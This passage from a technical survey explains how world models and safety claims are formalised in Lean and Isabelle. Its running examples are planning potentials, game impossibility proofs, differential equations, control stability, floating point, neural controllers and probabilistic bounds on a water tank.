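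Researchers in automated planning use the same inequality to guide searches for optimal plans. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) had the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol write potentials for 13 planning domains and prove in Lean that they satisfy the conditions. One domain is a lift that takes passengers to their floors. A valid potential for it adds two for each waiting passenger, who must board and leave, one for each passenger on board, who must leave, and one for each floor, other than the current one, that the lift still has to visit. It is valid because no single action lowers the total by more than one.

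Each domain took about 70 minutes and US$17.30 on average. With these potentials, the planner solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks, while Scorpion, a leading conventional planner, solved 272. But Pereira and colleagues started from domains whose rules were given, so the cost doesn't include learning a model. The proofs also assume certain facts about a task's starting state, such as that no two blocks sit directly on the same block, and the planner checks these before it starts. One of these checks exposed an error in a public benchmark, where a tile with a robot on it was also marked as clear.

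When the rules are given, one can also prove that every task in a domain has a solution. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) used the same OpenAI model to write, for each of 13 domains, a Lean program that takes any task and returns a plan. For 12 of the domains, the model also proved that the plan always works if the task meets constraints the researchers had written down.

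### Two levels that nobody can win

The harder test for learned models used a game in which a block moves around a grid and casts spells by clicking patterns on a panel. Spells make the block grow or shrink, teleport it, or fire a shot that opens gates. Moves and clicks use one unit each, a completed spell uses one more, fuel restores ten, and the winning move uses none. Pan and colleagues rearranged two levels and exhaustively searched the game program, covering about 906,000 configurations for one level and 1.4 million for the other. Winning took at least 19 units in one level and 36 in the other, so they set the budgets one unit lower, at 18 and 35.

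Their agent, now running on Claude Opus 5.5, played each level in three separate runs of up to eight attempts. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did the same on their own, with ordinary coding tools. After every attempt, the researchers asked whether the level could still be won and why.

| Agent | Runs with a Lean proof of impossibility | Correct minimum cost at first | Correct minimum cost after feedback |
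|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic World Model | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The first column of results is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers asked only their own agent for a Lean proof and gave it a Lean template to start from. The other two could argue in any form, so we learn little about what they could have proved. The minimum costs are a fairer comparison, although there were only two levels. In one run, Astra found a route with a cost of 22 and took that to be the minimum, but the route proves only that the minimum is at most 22.

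Two of the six Lean proofs were valid proofs about wrong models. On the first level, one run proved that winning requires a budget of at least 20, but its model omitted the rule that a block collects fuel by growing over it. On the second level, one run proved a minimum of 47 because the agent had attributed a failed shot to limited range when terrain had blocked it. The kernel correctly accepted both proofs, since the conclusions follow from the rules in the models. Both levels were in fact impossible, but with a budget of 19 on the first or 36 to 46 on the second, the same theorems would have ruled out a win that the game allows.

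Pan and colleagues then told the agent that a cheaper win existed, without describing it, and asked it to look for rules it could relax. Within four more attempts it had found both mistakes, revised the rules and proved new bounds. These agree with the game, except that one is a unit too high because that run charged for the winning move. The move is actually free, but nobody can observe that on a level that can't be won, and the researchers excused this error for every agent. It is encouraging that the agent could repair its rules, but the hint came from an exhaustive search of the real game, and someone with a proof about an unknown environment wouldn't get one.

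A list of the rules that a proof depends on can partly make up for that. In a further experiment, the researchers planted one wrong rule in an accurate model, gave Opus 5.5 the model and a valid proof based on it, and asked for a real move that the model predicts wrongly. On the first level, Opus succeeded in 16 of 42 runs when it had the rules and the evidence for them, and in 29 when it also had the list of rules used in the proof. Telling it which rule was wrong raised this only to 30. On the second level, the counts were 1, 3 and 5 out of 21. The search also takes many tokens (the word fragments that language models process), with a median of 3.3 million in runs that had the list.

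The researchers also planted errors to test what their checking procedure would catch on its own. It caught all 12 invalid certificates, all three mismatches between the Python and Lean models, and all three bounds that pointed the wrong way. A separate audit flagged the six theorems that were true only because nothing satisfied their hypotheses. But the procedure missed all 18 wrong rules and all six theorems about the wrong goal or an outdated model, which it could hardly have caught because Lean has no access to the game.

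### When a proof carries over to the game

If a model includes every move that the real game allows, then whatever is impossible in the model is impossible in the game, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues advise allowing too many possibilities rather than too few. Pan and colleagues require only a "sufficient cover" of a task, meaning a model that can reproduce, step by step, every optimal winning sequence of the real game. For tasks with a budget, the optimal sequences are those that use the least of it. If the real game can be won, it has an optimal winning sequence, and the model can reproduce it, so the model can be won too. A proof that the model cannot be won therefore shows that the real game cannot be won, even if the model omits most of the game.

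This condition is weaker, but I doubt it is any easier to establish. Suppose somebody has proved in the model that a task is impossible. If the task is also impossible in the game, there are no winning sequences to reproduce, so any model is a sufficient cover. If the task is possible, the model isn't a sufficient cover, because it rules out winning. The condition therefore holds exactly when the conclusion is true of the game, so it isn't independent evidence for that conclusion. It is more useful for tracing a mistake, because when a proof of impossibility turns out to be wrong about the game, the model must lack some step of a win that attains the game's true minimum, as the models with minimums of 20 and 47 did.

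To test their own proofs, Pan and colleagues used a stronger condition that a computer can check. They had the game program generate every possible move within the budget and tested each proof's potential or invariant on all of them. Five of the six proofs passed, two of them in versions repaired after feedback. For the three proofs about the second level, the researchers first had to extend the potentials to situations that the learned models left out. The sixth proof failed, although its minimum of 19 was correct. Its model let the block collect fuel where the game doesn't and missed a refund that the game gives.

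Ordinary programs outside Lean did most of this checking. For one altered level of the button game, Lean checked a table of all 52,500 moves between 7,500 configurations, though one still has to trust the program that extracted the table. Anyone who has the complete game program can settle the question by exhaustive search, as the researchers did before any agent started to play. If an environment has no such program, the evidence for its rules has to come from observation.

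The games make observation unusually informative. They are deterministic, so an action always has the same effect in the same state. The agent can restart a level after failing, without penalty, so it can try moves just to see what happens. Actions are discrete, and their results appear on the screen immediately. Pan and colleagues list richer hidden state, delayed feedback and randomness as untested. Randomness would undermine the method's first step, which rejects a conjecture after a single contradicting transition, because a valve sticking once doesn't disprove the conjecture that it opens 99% of the time.

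### Modelling what the agent does

Lean can also model the agent's own procedure. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models workflows, which are graphs of steps that each give a language model an instruction, such as to find a bug, write a fix or run the tests. Lean first checks the structure, for example that steps read only variables that earlier steps have written. Each step also has preconditions, which must hold before it runs, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. Lean checks that the postconditions of earlier steps supply the preconditions of later ones. After a real run, a third layer of checks looks for the step that failed to deliver what it should have.

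The middle layer assumes that if a step's preconditions hold, the language model can carry out the step and make its postconditions true. This assumption, called LLMExec, excludes the most likely failure, which is that the model doesn't fix the bug. Lean then only has to prove that the instructions fit together. That is a modest result, but workflows often fail the check. In one workflow, a step had to verify a fix using evidence from an earlier step but had no access to the earlier conversation.

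Workflows that pass seem to work better. On 50 hard software problems, three workflows that passed solved an average of 58% across five language models, while three that failed solved 43%. Six workflows is a small sample, and the ones that passed may have been better in other ways. Repairing a failing workflow gives more direct evidence. When Wang and colleagues gave the steps of one such workflow access to the earlier conversation, its success rate with GPT-5.2 rose from 52% to 62%.

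A language model also wrote the preconditions and postconditions from the English instructions. The researchers checked 1,460 of them by hand and found 36 mistakes, and correcting these didn't change whether any workflow passed. A language model has to judge after a run whether 158 of the 1,460 conditions hold, because they are too vague for a program to evaluate. One example is whether there is enough evidence that a fix is comprehensive.

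## Continuous motion, control and physics

Real water does not arrive one unit at a time. For a continuous version of the tank, let h(t) be the level after t minutes. Water flows in at one unit per minute, and the drain now has no valve, so water always leaves, at a rate equal to half the level. Then

dh/dt = 1 − h/2.

At level 2 the two flows balance. Above 2 the level falls, and below 2 it rises.

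The stepwise tank had a function, `step`, that computed the next state. Continuous time has no next moment, so this model can state only how fast the level changes. In Lean it becomes a condition on the whole history of the level:

```lean
def IsTankHistory (h : ℝ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t → HasDerivWithinAt h (1 - h t / 2) (Set.Ici 0) t
```

A history `h` meets the condition if its derivative is 1 − h/2 at every time from 0 onwards. `Set.Ici 0` is the set of those times, and using it means that values of `h` before time 0 don't affect the derivative at time 0.

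Mathlib's `HasDerivWithinAt` asserts that a derivative exists, while its `deriv` function only returns a value for the derivative at a point. Functions in Lean are total, so `deriv` must return a value even where no derivative exists, and by convention it returns 0. Suppose an author describes a sealed tank by requiring `deriv h t = 0` at every time. A level that jumps from 2 to 9 at noon satisfies this, because the derivative is 0 before and after noon and `deriv` returns 0 at noon by convention. `HasDerivWithinAt` rules out the jump because the level has no derivative at noon.

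### Existence, uniqueness and model error

The definition does not show that any history meets the condition. If none did, every theorem about tank histories would be vacuously true. The Picard–Lindelöf theorem proves that such a history exists over a short time interval. *Integral Curves and Flows on Banach Manifolds in Lean* (Yin and Kudryashov, 2026) describes a very general version of the theorem, parts of which are now in mathlib.

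The theorem mainly requires a constant K such that the rates of change at any two states differ by at most K times the distance between the states. For the tank, K is ½. The proof starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly. For a tank starting at 6, the first guess can be that it stays at 6. The equation then gives a rate of −2, so the next guess is 6 − 2t. Putting that into the equation gives a rate of −2 + t, so the following guess is 6 − 2t + t²/2. The guesses converge on the true history, 2 + 4e^(−t/2).

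Some plausible tanks fail the requirement, such as one that drains through a hole in the bottom. Its outflow rate is proportional to √h, whose slope is infinite at h = 0, so no K works there. Solutions also aren't unique. If nothing flows in and the tank is empty now, the equation allows it to have run dry a minute ago or last year.

The theorem also guarantees a solution only until it could leave the region where the author has bounded the rate. For a tank starting at 6, one application of the theorem covers less than two minutes, however large the region is. Safety claims often have no time limit, so the author must also prove that the solution continues forever.

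Isabelle has a library for ordinary differential equations. *Certified Qualitative Analysis of the SIR ODE and Reusable Scalar Lemmas* (Hulak, Ramos and de Queiroz, 2026) uses it to study a standard epidemic model, in which susceptible people S become infectious at a rate βSI and infectious people I recover at a rate γI. The paper proves that the model's solutions last forever. To avoid assuming this in the proof, it first shows that the numbers stay between zero and the size of the population at every time for which a solution exists. Such a solution can't grow without bound, so a theorem in the library extends it to all later times. The paper also proves that infections never rise if βS(0)/γ is at most 1, but not how many people the epidemic eventually infects.

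To prove uniqueness, Yin and Kudryashov use Grönwall's inequality, which is also useful for judging a world model. It compares two histories that obey an equation only approximately. If they start δ apart and their errors in the rate add up to at most ε, then after t minutes they are at most

δe^(Kt) + (ε/K)(e^(Kt) − 1)

apart. When δ and ε are both 0, the histories coincide. But one history can also be the model's and the other the real tank's, with ε as a limit on the model's error. Suppose the model is wrong by at most 0.01 units per minute. After ten minutes the inequality allows a gap of about 2.9 units, which is almost useless for a tank of this size. The gap can't actually exceed 0.02, because this tank corrects its own deviations. Grönwall's inequality misses that, since K measures how strongly the rate depends on the level and ignores the direction.

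### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function captures the direction. It assigns each state a number V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. For the tank, the target is 2 and V = (h − 2)² works:

dV/dt = 2(h − 2) · dh/dt = 2(h − 2)(1 − h/2) = −(h − 2)² = −V.

Calculus supplies the first step, and a Lean tactic for algebra does the rest:

```lean
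example (h : ℝ) : 2 * (h - 2) * (1 - h / 2) = -(h - 2) ^ 2 := by ring
```

Because V changes at a rate of −V, it shrinks in proportion to e^(−t). A tank that starts at level 6 has V = 16 at first, so after t minutes V is 16e^(−t) and the level is within 4e^(−t/2) of 2. After ten minutes, the level is within 0.03 of 2. The level never rises above 6, so the tank meets its safety specification, which requires a level of at most 10.

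This argument is useful mainly because it doesn't need a formula for h, and most nonlinear equations have no such formula. A Lyapunov function is a certificate, like the potentials that bound the cost of winning a game.

*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) presents a library built around such results. Its central theorem concerns stability, meaning that the system stays as close to the target as required if it starts close enough. The theorem applies to any rule that gives the state after a given time, whether time is continuous or comes in steps. V must be continuous, and the states where V is below some positive bound must form a compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded one). The target can be a set of states, such as the levels 7 and 8 in the original tank. The proof doesn't assume that the state moves smoothly, so the theorem also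 covers systems that jump.

The library's other main result is the small-gain theorem, by which a feedback loop of two components is stable if the product of their gains is below 1. Suppose a disturbance at the valve changes the level by at most 1.2 times its own size, and the controller responds to a change in level by moving the valve at most half as much. The gains are then 1.2 and 0.5, so a disturbance returns to the valve at no more than 0.6 of its original size, then 0.36, and so on. The total is at most 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the original.

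Textbooks usually assume that the loop has exactly one response to every input. Doll and Shames drop this assumption by treating the loop as a relation between inputs and responses, which also simplified the Lean proof. But the theorem bounds only the responses that exist, so if a badly specified loop has no response to some input, the bound is trivially true for that input.

Before proving any of this, they had to define signals of finite size over every bounded period and fill gaps in mathlib's treatment of neighbourhoods. The larger gap, still open when they wrote, was that mathlib had no general theorem that solutions of a differential equation exist for all time, so they could not fully prove stability starting from an arbitrary equation. Their worked example, dx/dt = −rx, has a solution with a simple formula. It also describes our tank, with x = h − 2 and r = ½. Mathlib also lacked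 the existence theorem they need to connect differential equations to the small-gain theorem, one that allows inputs to jump, as when a valve snaps open. Random inflow would also require stochastic differential equations.

### Enclosures and hybrid systems

Lean came to this area later than Isabelle and Rocq. Doll and Shames acknowledge that others had already formalised the small-gain theorem in Isabelle and LaSalle's invariance principle, a related stability theorem, in Rocq. Work on differential equations in Isabelle goes back to 2012, when Fabian Immler and Johannes Hölzl proved the Picard–Lindelöf theorem and verified a numerical method for approximating solutions.

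A verified method returns an enclosure, a range that is guaranteed to contain the true value. For the tank starting at 6, an ordinary simulation might take a step of 0.1 minutes at the initial rate of −2 and report 5.8. The fall slows during the step, and a bound on how quickly it slows shows that the true level is between 5.8 and 5.805. A verified solver carries such a range from step to step and widens it to cover rounding errors. Immler's 2018 dissertation, *A Verified ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, applied this approach to the Lorenz equations. Warwick Tucker's proof that these equations are chaotic depended on a long computer calculation, which Immler's verified program certified.

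Many real systems are hybrid, meaning that a controller acts at separate moments while the physics runs continuously. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover built for these systems. Its language, differential dynamic logic, can describe a tank with a valve in a few lines:

```text
( ((?h ≥ 8; d := 2) ∪ (?h < 8; d := 0));
  t := 0;
  {h' = 1 − d, t' = 1 & t ≤ 1} )*
```

The controller tests the level and sets the drain rate `d` to 2 or 0. Water then flows for at most one minute, and the star repeats the cycle any number of times. We can use the invariant h ≤ 9 to prove that a tank starting at 8 or lower never exceeds 10. The level falls when the drain is open, and rises by at most 1 from a starting level below 8 when the drain is shut. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses the same control-then-motion loop for a vehicle that follows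 waypoints.

Such steps usually leave a statement about real arithmetic, which KeYmaera X passes to an outside program. The Autoware paper uses Wolfram Engine, and a proof log in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) contains calls to the solver Z3. Anyone relying on the result has to trust those programs too. *Predicate Transformer Semantics for Hybrid Systems* (2019) offers similar reasoning rules inside Isabelle, built on Immler and Hölzl's theorem, and Isabelle's kernel checks the proofs. A Lean version of the logic has also begun to appear in dLean, a 2026 software repository by Enes and Prebet cited in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026).

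So Lean has caught up with Isabelle in general theory, and in places gone further. Yin and Kudryashov believe theirs is the first formal proof that solutions exist and are unique on manifolds, which are curved spaces such as the set of orientations of a drone. The possible velocities at each point of a manifold form a separate space. Lean can make that space a type that depends on the point, but Isabelle can't, which Immler and a colleague described as a setback. Yin and Kudryashov's work computes nothing, though, so somebody who needs a guaranteed range for one awkward nonlinear system is probably still better off with Isabelle.

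### Physical meaning and units

Physicists have started a shared Lean library called Physlib, formed by merging PhysLean with a library for quantum information. Its topics range from basic electromagnetism to quantum field theory and string theory. Krippendorf and colleagues explain that it has no single set of axioms for physics. Each development may start from whatever model suits its question, and later work can connect the models. A separate layer, PhyslibAlpha, accepts contributions after a lighter review. Formalisation has already shown that a widely cited 2006 condition for the stability of a model with two Higgs fields misses a marginal case.

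It is reasonable to start from a small model if readers can tell what it leaves out. Krippendorf and colleagues state in a comment above their definition of a particle that the particle is nonrelativistic and moves in one dimension, and that the definition omits its other properties. They want such documentation to explain what each object represents, what the author has assumed, and when the model applies. For the continuous tank, the documentation should explain that outflow proportional to the level suits slow flow through a long, narrow pipe better than flow through a hole, and that the ½ has to come from measurement. It should also warn that the equation doesn't account for the tank's rim at 10, so it allows a level of 12, and the water above 10 drains normally instead of spilling.

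Comments can be wrong, so Krippendorf and colleagues also recommend proving lemmas that check a definition, such as known special cases and limits. For the tank, one might prove that an empty tank fills at one unit per minute and that a tank at 2 stays at 2. They warn against lemmas with impressive names whose proofs only unfold a definition that already contains the result.

Units are easy to get wrong because a real number in Lean has none. The ½ in the tank's equation is a rate per minute. If someone switches to seconds and forgets to replace ½ with 1/120, Lean will still accept the theorem about convergence, even though the modelled drain will be sixty times too strong.

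An author can record each quantity's dimensions in its type, as powers of length and time. Lean then rejects an attempt to add a level to a flow rate. Multiplying quantities adds their powers, so a general theorem about products may need casts, as the vectors of length n + m and m + n did. A lighter solution is to keep plain real numbers and run a separate dimension checker, which Krippendorf and colleagues list among the tools worth building for physics. Both approaches would miss the faulty ½, because minutes and seconds have the same dimension, unless the types also recorded the unit.

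### Real numbers in the proof, floating point in the machine

Controllers compute with approximations of real numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, and the processor rounds after every operation. The rounding is usually harmless, but it can stop a simulation from progressing. Suppose a program simulates the tank from level 6 in steps of a ten-millionth of a minute, which would be very accurate in exact arithmetic. Each step should lower the level by 0.0000002. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 6 are almost 0.0000005 apart, so the processor rounds the result back to 6 and the simulated level never falls.

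Someone can also deliberately exploit rounding to defeat a proof. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jia and Rinard, who used numerical error to refute claims that neural networks were robust to small changes in their input.

Lean's kernel cannot reason about the language's built-in floating-point arithmetic, because outside code performs it. Rocq users have Flocq, a mature library that treats a floating-point operation as exact arithmetic followed by rounding. TorchLean, a Lean framework for neural networks, borrows this idea for proofs about accumulated error. It also has an executable model that reproduces 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit. George and colleagues proved that the two models agree for the core operations as long as no result overflows or becomes undefined.

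An actual processor may not match the bit-level model, since compilers may reorder additions or merge operations. TorchLean states the match as a named hypothesis, so it appears in any theorem about the deployed system. The floating-point standard largely leaves functions such as e^x to software libraries, so two machines that both follow the standard may compute different values for 4e^(−t/2).

### Neural controllers

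A neural network could also decide how far to open the drain. The earlier stability argument relied on a line of algebra, but a network may have thousands of weights and no useful formula. A verifier can instead divide the states into boxes and bound dV/dt on each.

For example, in the tank without a valve, when the level h is between 3 and 4, 2(h − 2) is between 2 and 4, and 1 − h/2 is between −1 and −½. Their product, dV/dt, is therefore between −4 and −1, so this one calculation shows that V decreases at all of the infinitely many levels in the box. Between 1.5 and 2.5, though, the two factors range over −1 to 1 and −¼ to ¼, so the method gives an upper bound of ¼ for dV/dt, although the true maximum is 0. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the two factors always having opposite signs, and smaller boxes around 2 have the same problem. Verifiers therefore often leave out a small region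 around the target, or use tighter methods such as CROWN, which bounds each quantity in a network by linear functions of the input.

TorchLean keeps three things apart: the specification of what a network computes, the code that runs it, and the proofs. Its programs resemble those of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and translate into a graph of operations with a precise mathematical meaning. The same graph can work with real numbers, intervals or 32-bit numbers. What supports a claim depends on which part it concerns:

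| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation computes the derivative of a network, if the rule for each operation is correct | Lean proof |
| Interval bounds contain the network's true values, for supported operations | Lean proof |
| Translation into a graph preserves a program's meaning | Lean proof for a restricted class of programs |
| Bounds from an outside solver are valid | Checking program written in Lean |
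| Graphics cards and processors match the specification | Assumption, sometimes with tests |

A checking program gives weaker support than a proof in the kernel. In one test on 30 benchmark properties of image classifiers, TorchLean's checker ran on ordinary floating-point numbers, which the kernel can't reason about. Interval bounds established none of the properties, TorchLean's CROWN bounds established 6, and an outside solver established 13.

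For controllers, an outside program trains a network together with a candidate Lyapunov function, and TorchLean checks the conditions over regions of states. George and colleagues timed one stage of this process, a search for states that violate the conditions. The search took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's bit-level arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long. In the TorchLean run, seven of the ten candidates still had a positive loss, which indicates a violation, and the reported upper bound on the loss over a small box was 0.187, also positive. The experiment demonstrates a workflow but does not prove that the controller is stable.

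The world model may also lie outside Lean. In one example from the TorchLean framework's guide *Reinforcement Learning Stack*, a grid world is defined in Lean, so theorems can refer to its rules. In another, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart in a Python simulator. For the simulator, TorchLean checks that each message has the right shape, a legal action and finite numbers within the expected range, but a simulator with the wrong gravity would still pass these checks.

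## Probability and random processes

Every tank so far behaves the same way whenever it starts from the same level, but real drains sometimes jam. Suppose that each time the valve opens, the drain fails with probability 0.01, regardless of what happened before. When it fails, the level rises by one instead of falling by one, so three failures in a row take the water from 8 to 11. No proof can show that this tank never overflows, because if it runs forever it overflows with probability 1, after about two million steps on average. A usable safety specification needs a time limit and an acceptable probability of overflow within that limit.

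Isabelle has long handled probability better than the reputation of proof assistants suggests, and Lean now does too. Avigad, Hölzl and Serafin proved the central limit theorem in Isabelle about a decade ago, and results already in Lean's mathlib are enough to prove a good bound for the random tank. Some of the machinery is awkward to use, and there are still large gaps in the treatment of continuous-time noise and of uncertainty without known probabilities.

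### Measures and Markov kernels

If the tank has only five possible levels, a probability distribution is a list of five numbers that add up to 1. If the level can be any real number, each exact level may have probability 0, so a distribution has to assign probabilities to sets of levels. For many distributions, no consistent assignment covers every set of real numbers, so mathematicians first choose which sets to include. A measurable space is a set together with a collection of chosen subsets, called measurable. The collection must contain the complement of each member and the union of any countable list of members. A measure gives each measurable subset a size, and the size of a union of countably many non-overlapping measurable subsets is the sum of their sizes. A probability measure is a measure that gives the whole space size 1.

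A random step needs a distribution for each state it can start from. Mathlib's definition, which Degenne (2025) explains in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, has two fields:

```lean
structure Kernel (S T : Type*) [MeasurableSpace S] [MeasurableSpace T] where
  toFun : S → Measure T
  measurable' : Measurable toFun
```

The first field assigns a measure on `T` to each state in `S`. The second requires the measure of each measurable set in `T` to be a measurable function of the state, which makes it possible to average over a random starting state. A Markov kernel is a `Kernel` whose measures are all probability measures.

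Degenne illustrates Markov kernels with a weather model. After a day of good weather, the next day is good with probability 0.8, and after a bad day it is good with probability 0.4. Composing the kernel with itself gives the forecast for two days ahead. If today is good, the day after tomorrow is good with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72.

The composition-product keeps tomorrow's weather, which composition discards, and gives a joint distribution over the weather on both days. After a good day, the next two days are both good with probability 0.64, good then bad with probability 0.16, bad then good with probability 0.08, and both bad with probability 0.12. The second Markov kernel in a composition-product may depend on the starting state as well as the intermediate one.

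Disintegration works in the opposite direction, splitting a joint distribution into a distribution for one part and a Markov kernel that gives the other part's distribution once the first is known. If someone learns that the day after tomorrow will be good, then tomorrow is good with probability 0.64/0.72, or 8/9. Mathlib defines conditional distributions this way, including the posterior distributions of Bayesian statistics. A controller that infers the water level from a sensor reading does the same calculation.

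For the weather, this only requires division. A sensor that returns a real number is harder, because each exact reading may have probability 0, which makes the division 0/0. The disintegration theorem still provides a conditional distribution for every reading if the inferred quantity takes values in a standard Borel space, such as the real numbers or most other spaces in applied mathematics. According to mathlib's *Regular conditional probability distribution*, the problem in other spaces is that each set's conditional probability is fixed only up to a set of readings with total probability 0. There can be uncountably many sets, so it may be impossible to choose conditional probabilities that together form a measure.

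Even in a standard Borel space, two correct conditional distributions can disagree on a set of readings that has probability 0. A theorem about what follows from a reading of exactly 8.2 may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice between them, but a theorem about almost every reading does not.

### From one step to a whole history

Composition-products can describe the first thousand steps of a tank, but the claim that the tank eventually overflows requires a probability measure on infinite histories. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem builds this measure from a Markov kernel for each step, which takes the whole history so far and gives a distribution for the next state. The theorem combines these kernels into a single Markov kernel from starting states to infinite histories, the only one that agrees with them over every finite number of steps.

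The proof begins with events that depend on finitely many steps, such as an overflow by step 50, whose probabilities are already known. These probabilities extend to infinite histories if they tend to 0 along every sequence of such events in which each event contains the next and no history belongs to all of them. Suppose the probabilities in such a sequence all stay above some positive number ε. Then there is a first state from which every event has probability at least ε, because each event's original probability is an average over first states and would otherwise eventually fall below ε. The same argument gives a second state, then a third, and so on. Together these states form a history that belongs to every event, which is a contradiction.

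In *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, Marion (2025) describes how the theorem was added to mathlib. The mathlib version can start from any partial history. Marion also proves that, once the first *b* steps are known, the expected value of any quantity with a finite expectation equals its expected value when the process is restarted from those steps. Proofs about random processes use this result constantly. Johannes Hölzl had already formalised the theorem in Isabelle in 2017, in work on Markov processes. Isabelle has no dependent types, so Hölzl's states must have the same type at every step, which is no restriction for the tank.

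### Bounding the probability of an overflow

To ask whether the random tank overflows within 1,000 steps, we can make level 11 absorbing, so that a tank that reaches it stays there. A tank that starts at 8 then only ever visits levels 7 to 11. The certificate is the function

V(x) = 99^(x−11),

which is 1 at level 11 and 99 times smaller with each level down. The number 99 comes from the drain, which is 99 times as likely to work as to fail. At level 8, the expected value of V after one step is

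0.99 × 99^(−4) + 0.01 × 99^(−2) = 99^(−3),

which is V(8), so the expected value doesn't change. The same holds at levels 9 and 10. At level 7 the valve is shut and the water always rises to 8, so V increases from 99^(−4) to 99^(−3), a rise of about 1.02 × 10⁻⁶.

The expected value of V therefore grows by at most 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ per step. It starts at about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, so after 1,000 steps it is at most about 0.00102. Since V is never negative and equals 1 at level 11, the probability of being at level 11 can't exceed the expected value of V. So the probability that the tank overflows within 1,000 steps is at most about 0.00102.

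The true probability is about 0.000504. The bound is twice as large because it counts a rise at every step, although the rise happens only at level 7 and the tank can be at level 7 at most every other step.

In Lean, a type with five levels satisfies all the measurability conditions automatically. The arithmetic takes two lines:

```lean
example : (99/100 : ℚ) / 99^4 + (1/100) / 99^2 = 1 / 99^3 := by norm_num
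example : (1 : ℚ) / 99^3 + 1000 * (1/99^3 - 1/99^4) < 103/100000 := by norm_num
```

Mathlib's rule for integrating over a composition turns the one-step calculation into a bound on the expected value of V at the next step, and induction extends this to 1,000 steps. The proof then applies mathlib's *Markov's inequality*, by which a non-negative random quantity X is at least ε with probability at most E(X)/ε, taking ε = 1. It doesn't need the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, because an absorbing level records in the current state whether an overflow has happened.

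If the model keeps running after an overflow, the final level doesn't show whether the tank overflowed, because the tank might overflow at step 400 and be back at 8 by step 1,000. We can let the water go above 11 and use the same formula for V there. The values of V along a history then form a submartingale, which mathlib's *Martingales* defines as a process whose expected later value, given what is known so far, is never below its current value. Doob's maximal inequality, in mathlib's *Optional stopping theorem (fair game theorem)*, bounds the probability that the highest value of a non-negative submartingale reaches a given threshold. It gives the same limit of 0.00102 on the probability that the level reaches 11 within 1,000 steps. Marion's theorem about restarting the process would let us prove that V is a submartingale.

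### Side conditions, brackets and default values

The tank avoids most of the awkwardness because it is finite. On paper, calling X a random variable already implies that X is a measurable function. In Lean this is a separate hypothesis that users have to prove repeatedly. Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025), in *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean*, found this so tedious that they added a predicate to mathlib that states in one hypothesis that X is measurable and has a given distribution. Tactics can also prove many routine measurability facts automatically.

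Without this condition, it is sometimes impossible to prove a statement that looks obvious. If a history is certain to be x, the probability that it is anything else should be 0. Marion could not prove this in Lean for an arbitrary measurable space because the set of all histories other than x may not be measurable. Marion therefore had to rewrite the argument in terms of pairs of histories. The difficulty doesn't arise for finite types or real numbers.

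Products cause the same trouble as the vectors of length n + m and m + n. A list of three states can have the type (X × Y) × Z or X × (Y × Z), and Lean treats these as different types. Degenne points out that one cannot state that composition-products are associative without inserting conversions between the two types. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem chains composition-products indefinitely, so Marion redesigned the Markov kernels to take a history up to time *a* and return a distribution over histories up to time *b*, copying the part that is already fixed. Each kernel's output then has the same type as the next kernel's input, so ordinary composition is enough.

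Default values pose a greater risk to a safety claim. Several of mathlib's operations require s-finite kernels, which are countable sums of kernels that each have bounded total size. For any other kernel, these operations return the measure 0, much as mathlib returns 0 for 1/0. That measure gives every event probability 0, so a model built from an unsuitable kernel would satisfy any upper limit on the probability of an overflow. A simple check is to prove that the total probability is 1. Lean can usually do this automatically for models assembled from Markov kernels, because mathlib contains proofs that its operations on Markov kernels produce Markov kernels.

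### Distributions over functions

An engineer who is unsure which function relates water level to outflow may want to define a probability distribution over functions, draw one at random and evaluate it at a random level. Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that standard probability theory can't support this for the set of all measurable functions from real numbers to real numbers. No matter which sets of functions we call measurable, the operation that takes a function f and a number r and returns f(r) is not measurable, so the result of a random evaluation may have no distribution.

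This matters for probabilistic programs, the kind of world model that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* favours, because they can pass functions like any other value. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) gives a program for fitting a line. It draws a random slope and intercept, returns the line as a function, and adjusts the distribution over lines to five noisy observations.

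Heunen and colleagues solve the problem by starting from random variables. A quasi-Borel space is a set X with a collection of functions from the real numbers to X, which serve as its random variables. The real number acts as the source of randomness. The collection must meet three conditions:

- Every constant function belongs to it.
- If α belongs to it and f is a measurable function on the real numbers, then the function that applies f first and α second also belongs.
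- If someone divides the real numbers into countably many measurable pieces and uses a different member on each piece, the combined function belongs.

A probability measure on X consists of one of these random variables and an ordinary probability measure on the real numbers. A function from one quasi-Borel space to another is allowed if it turns random variables into random variables. The allowed functions form a quasi-Borel space, and evaluation, which applies a function to an argument, is also allowed. For the real numbers and other standard Borel spaces, the allowed functions are exactly the measurable ones, so existing results carry over.

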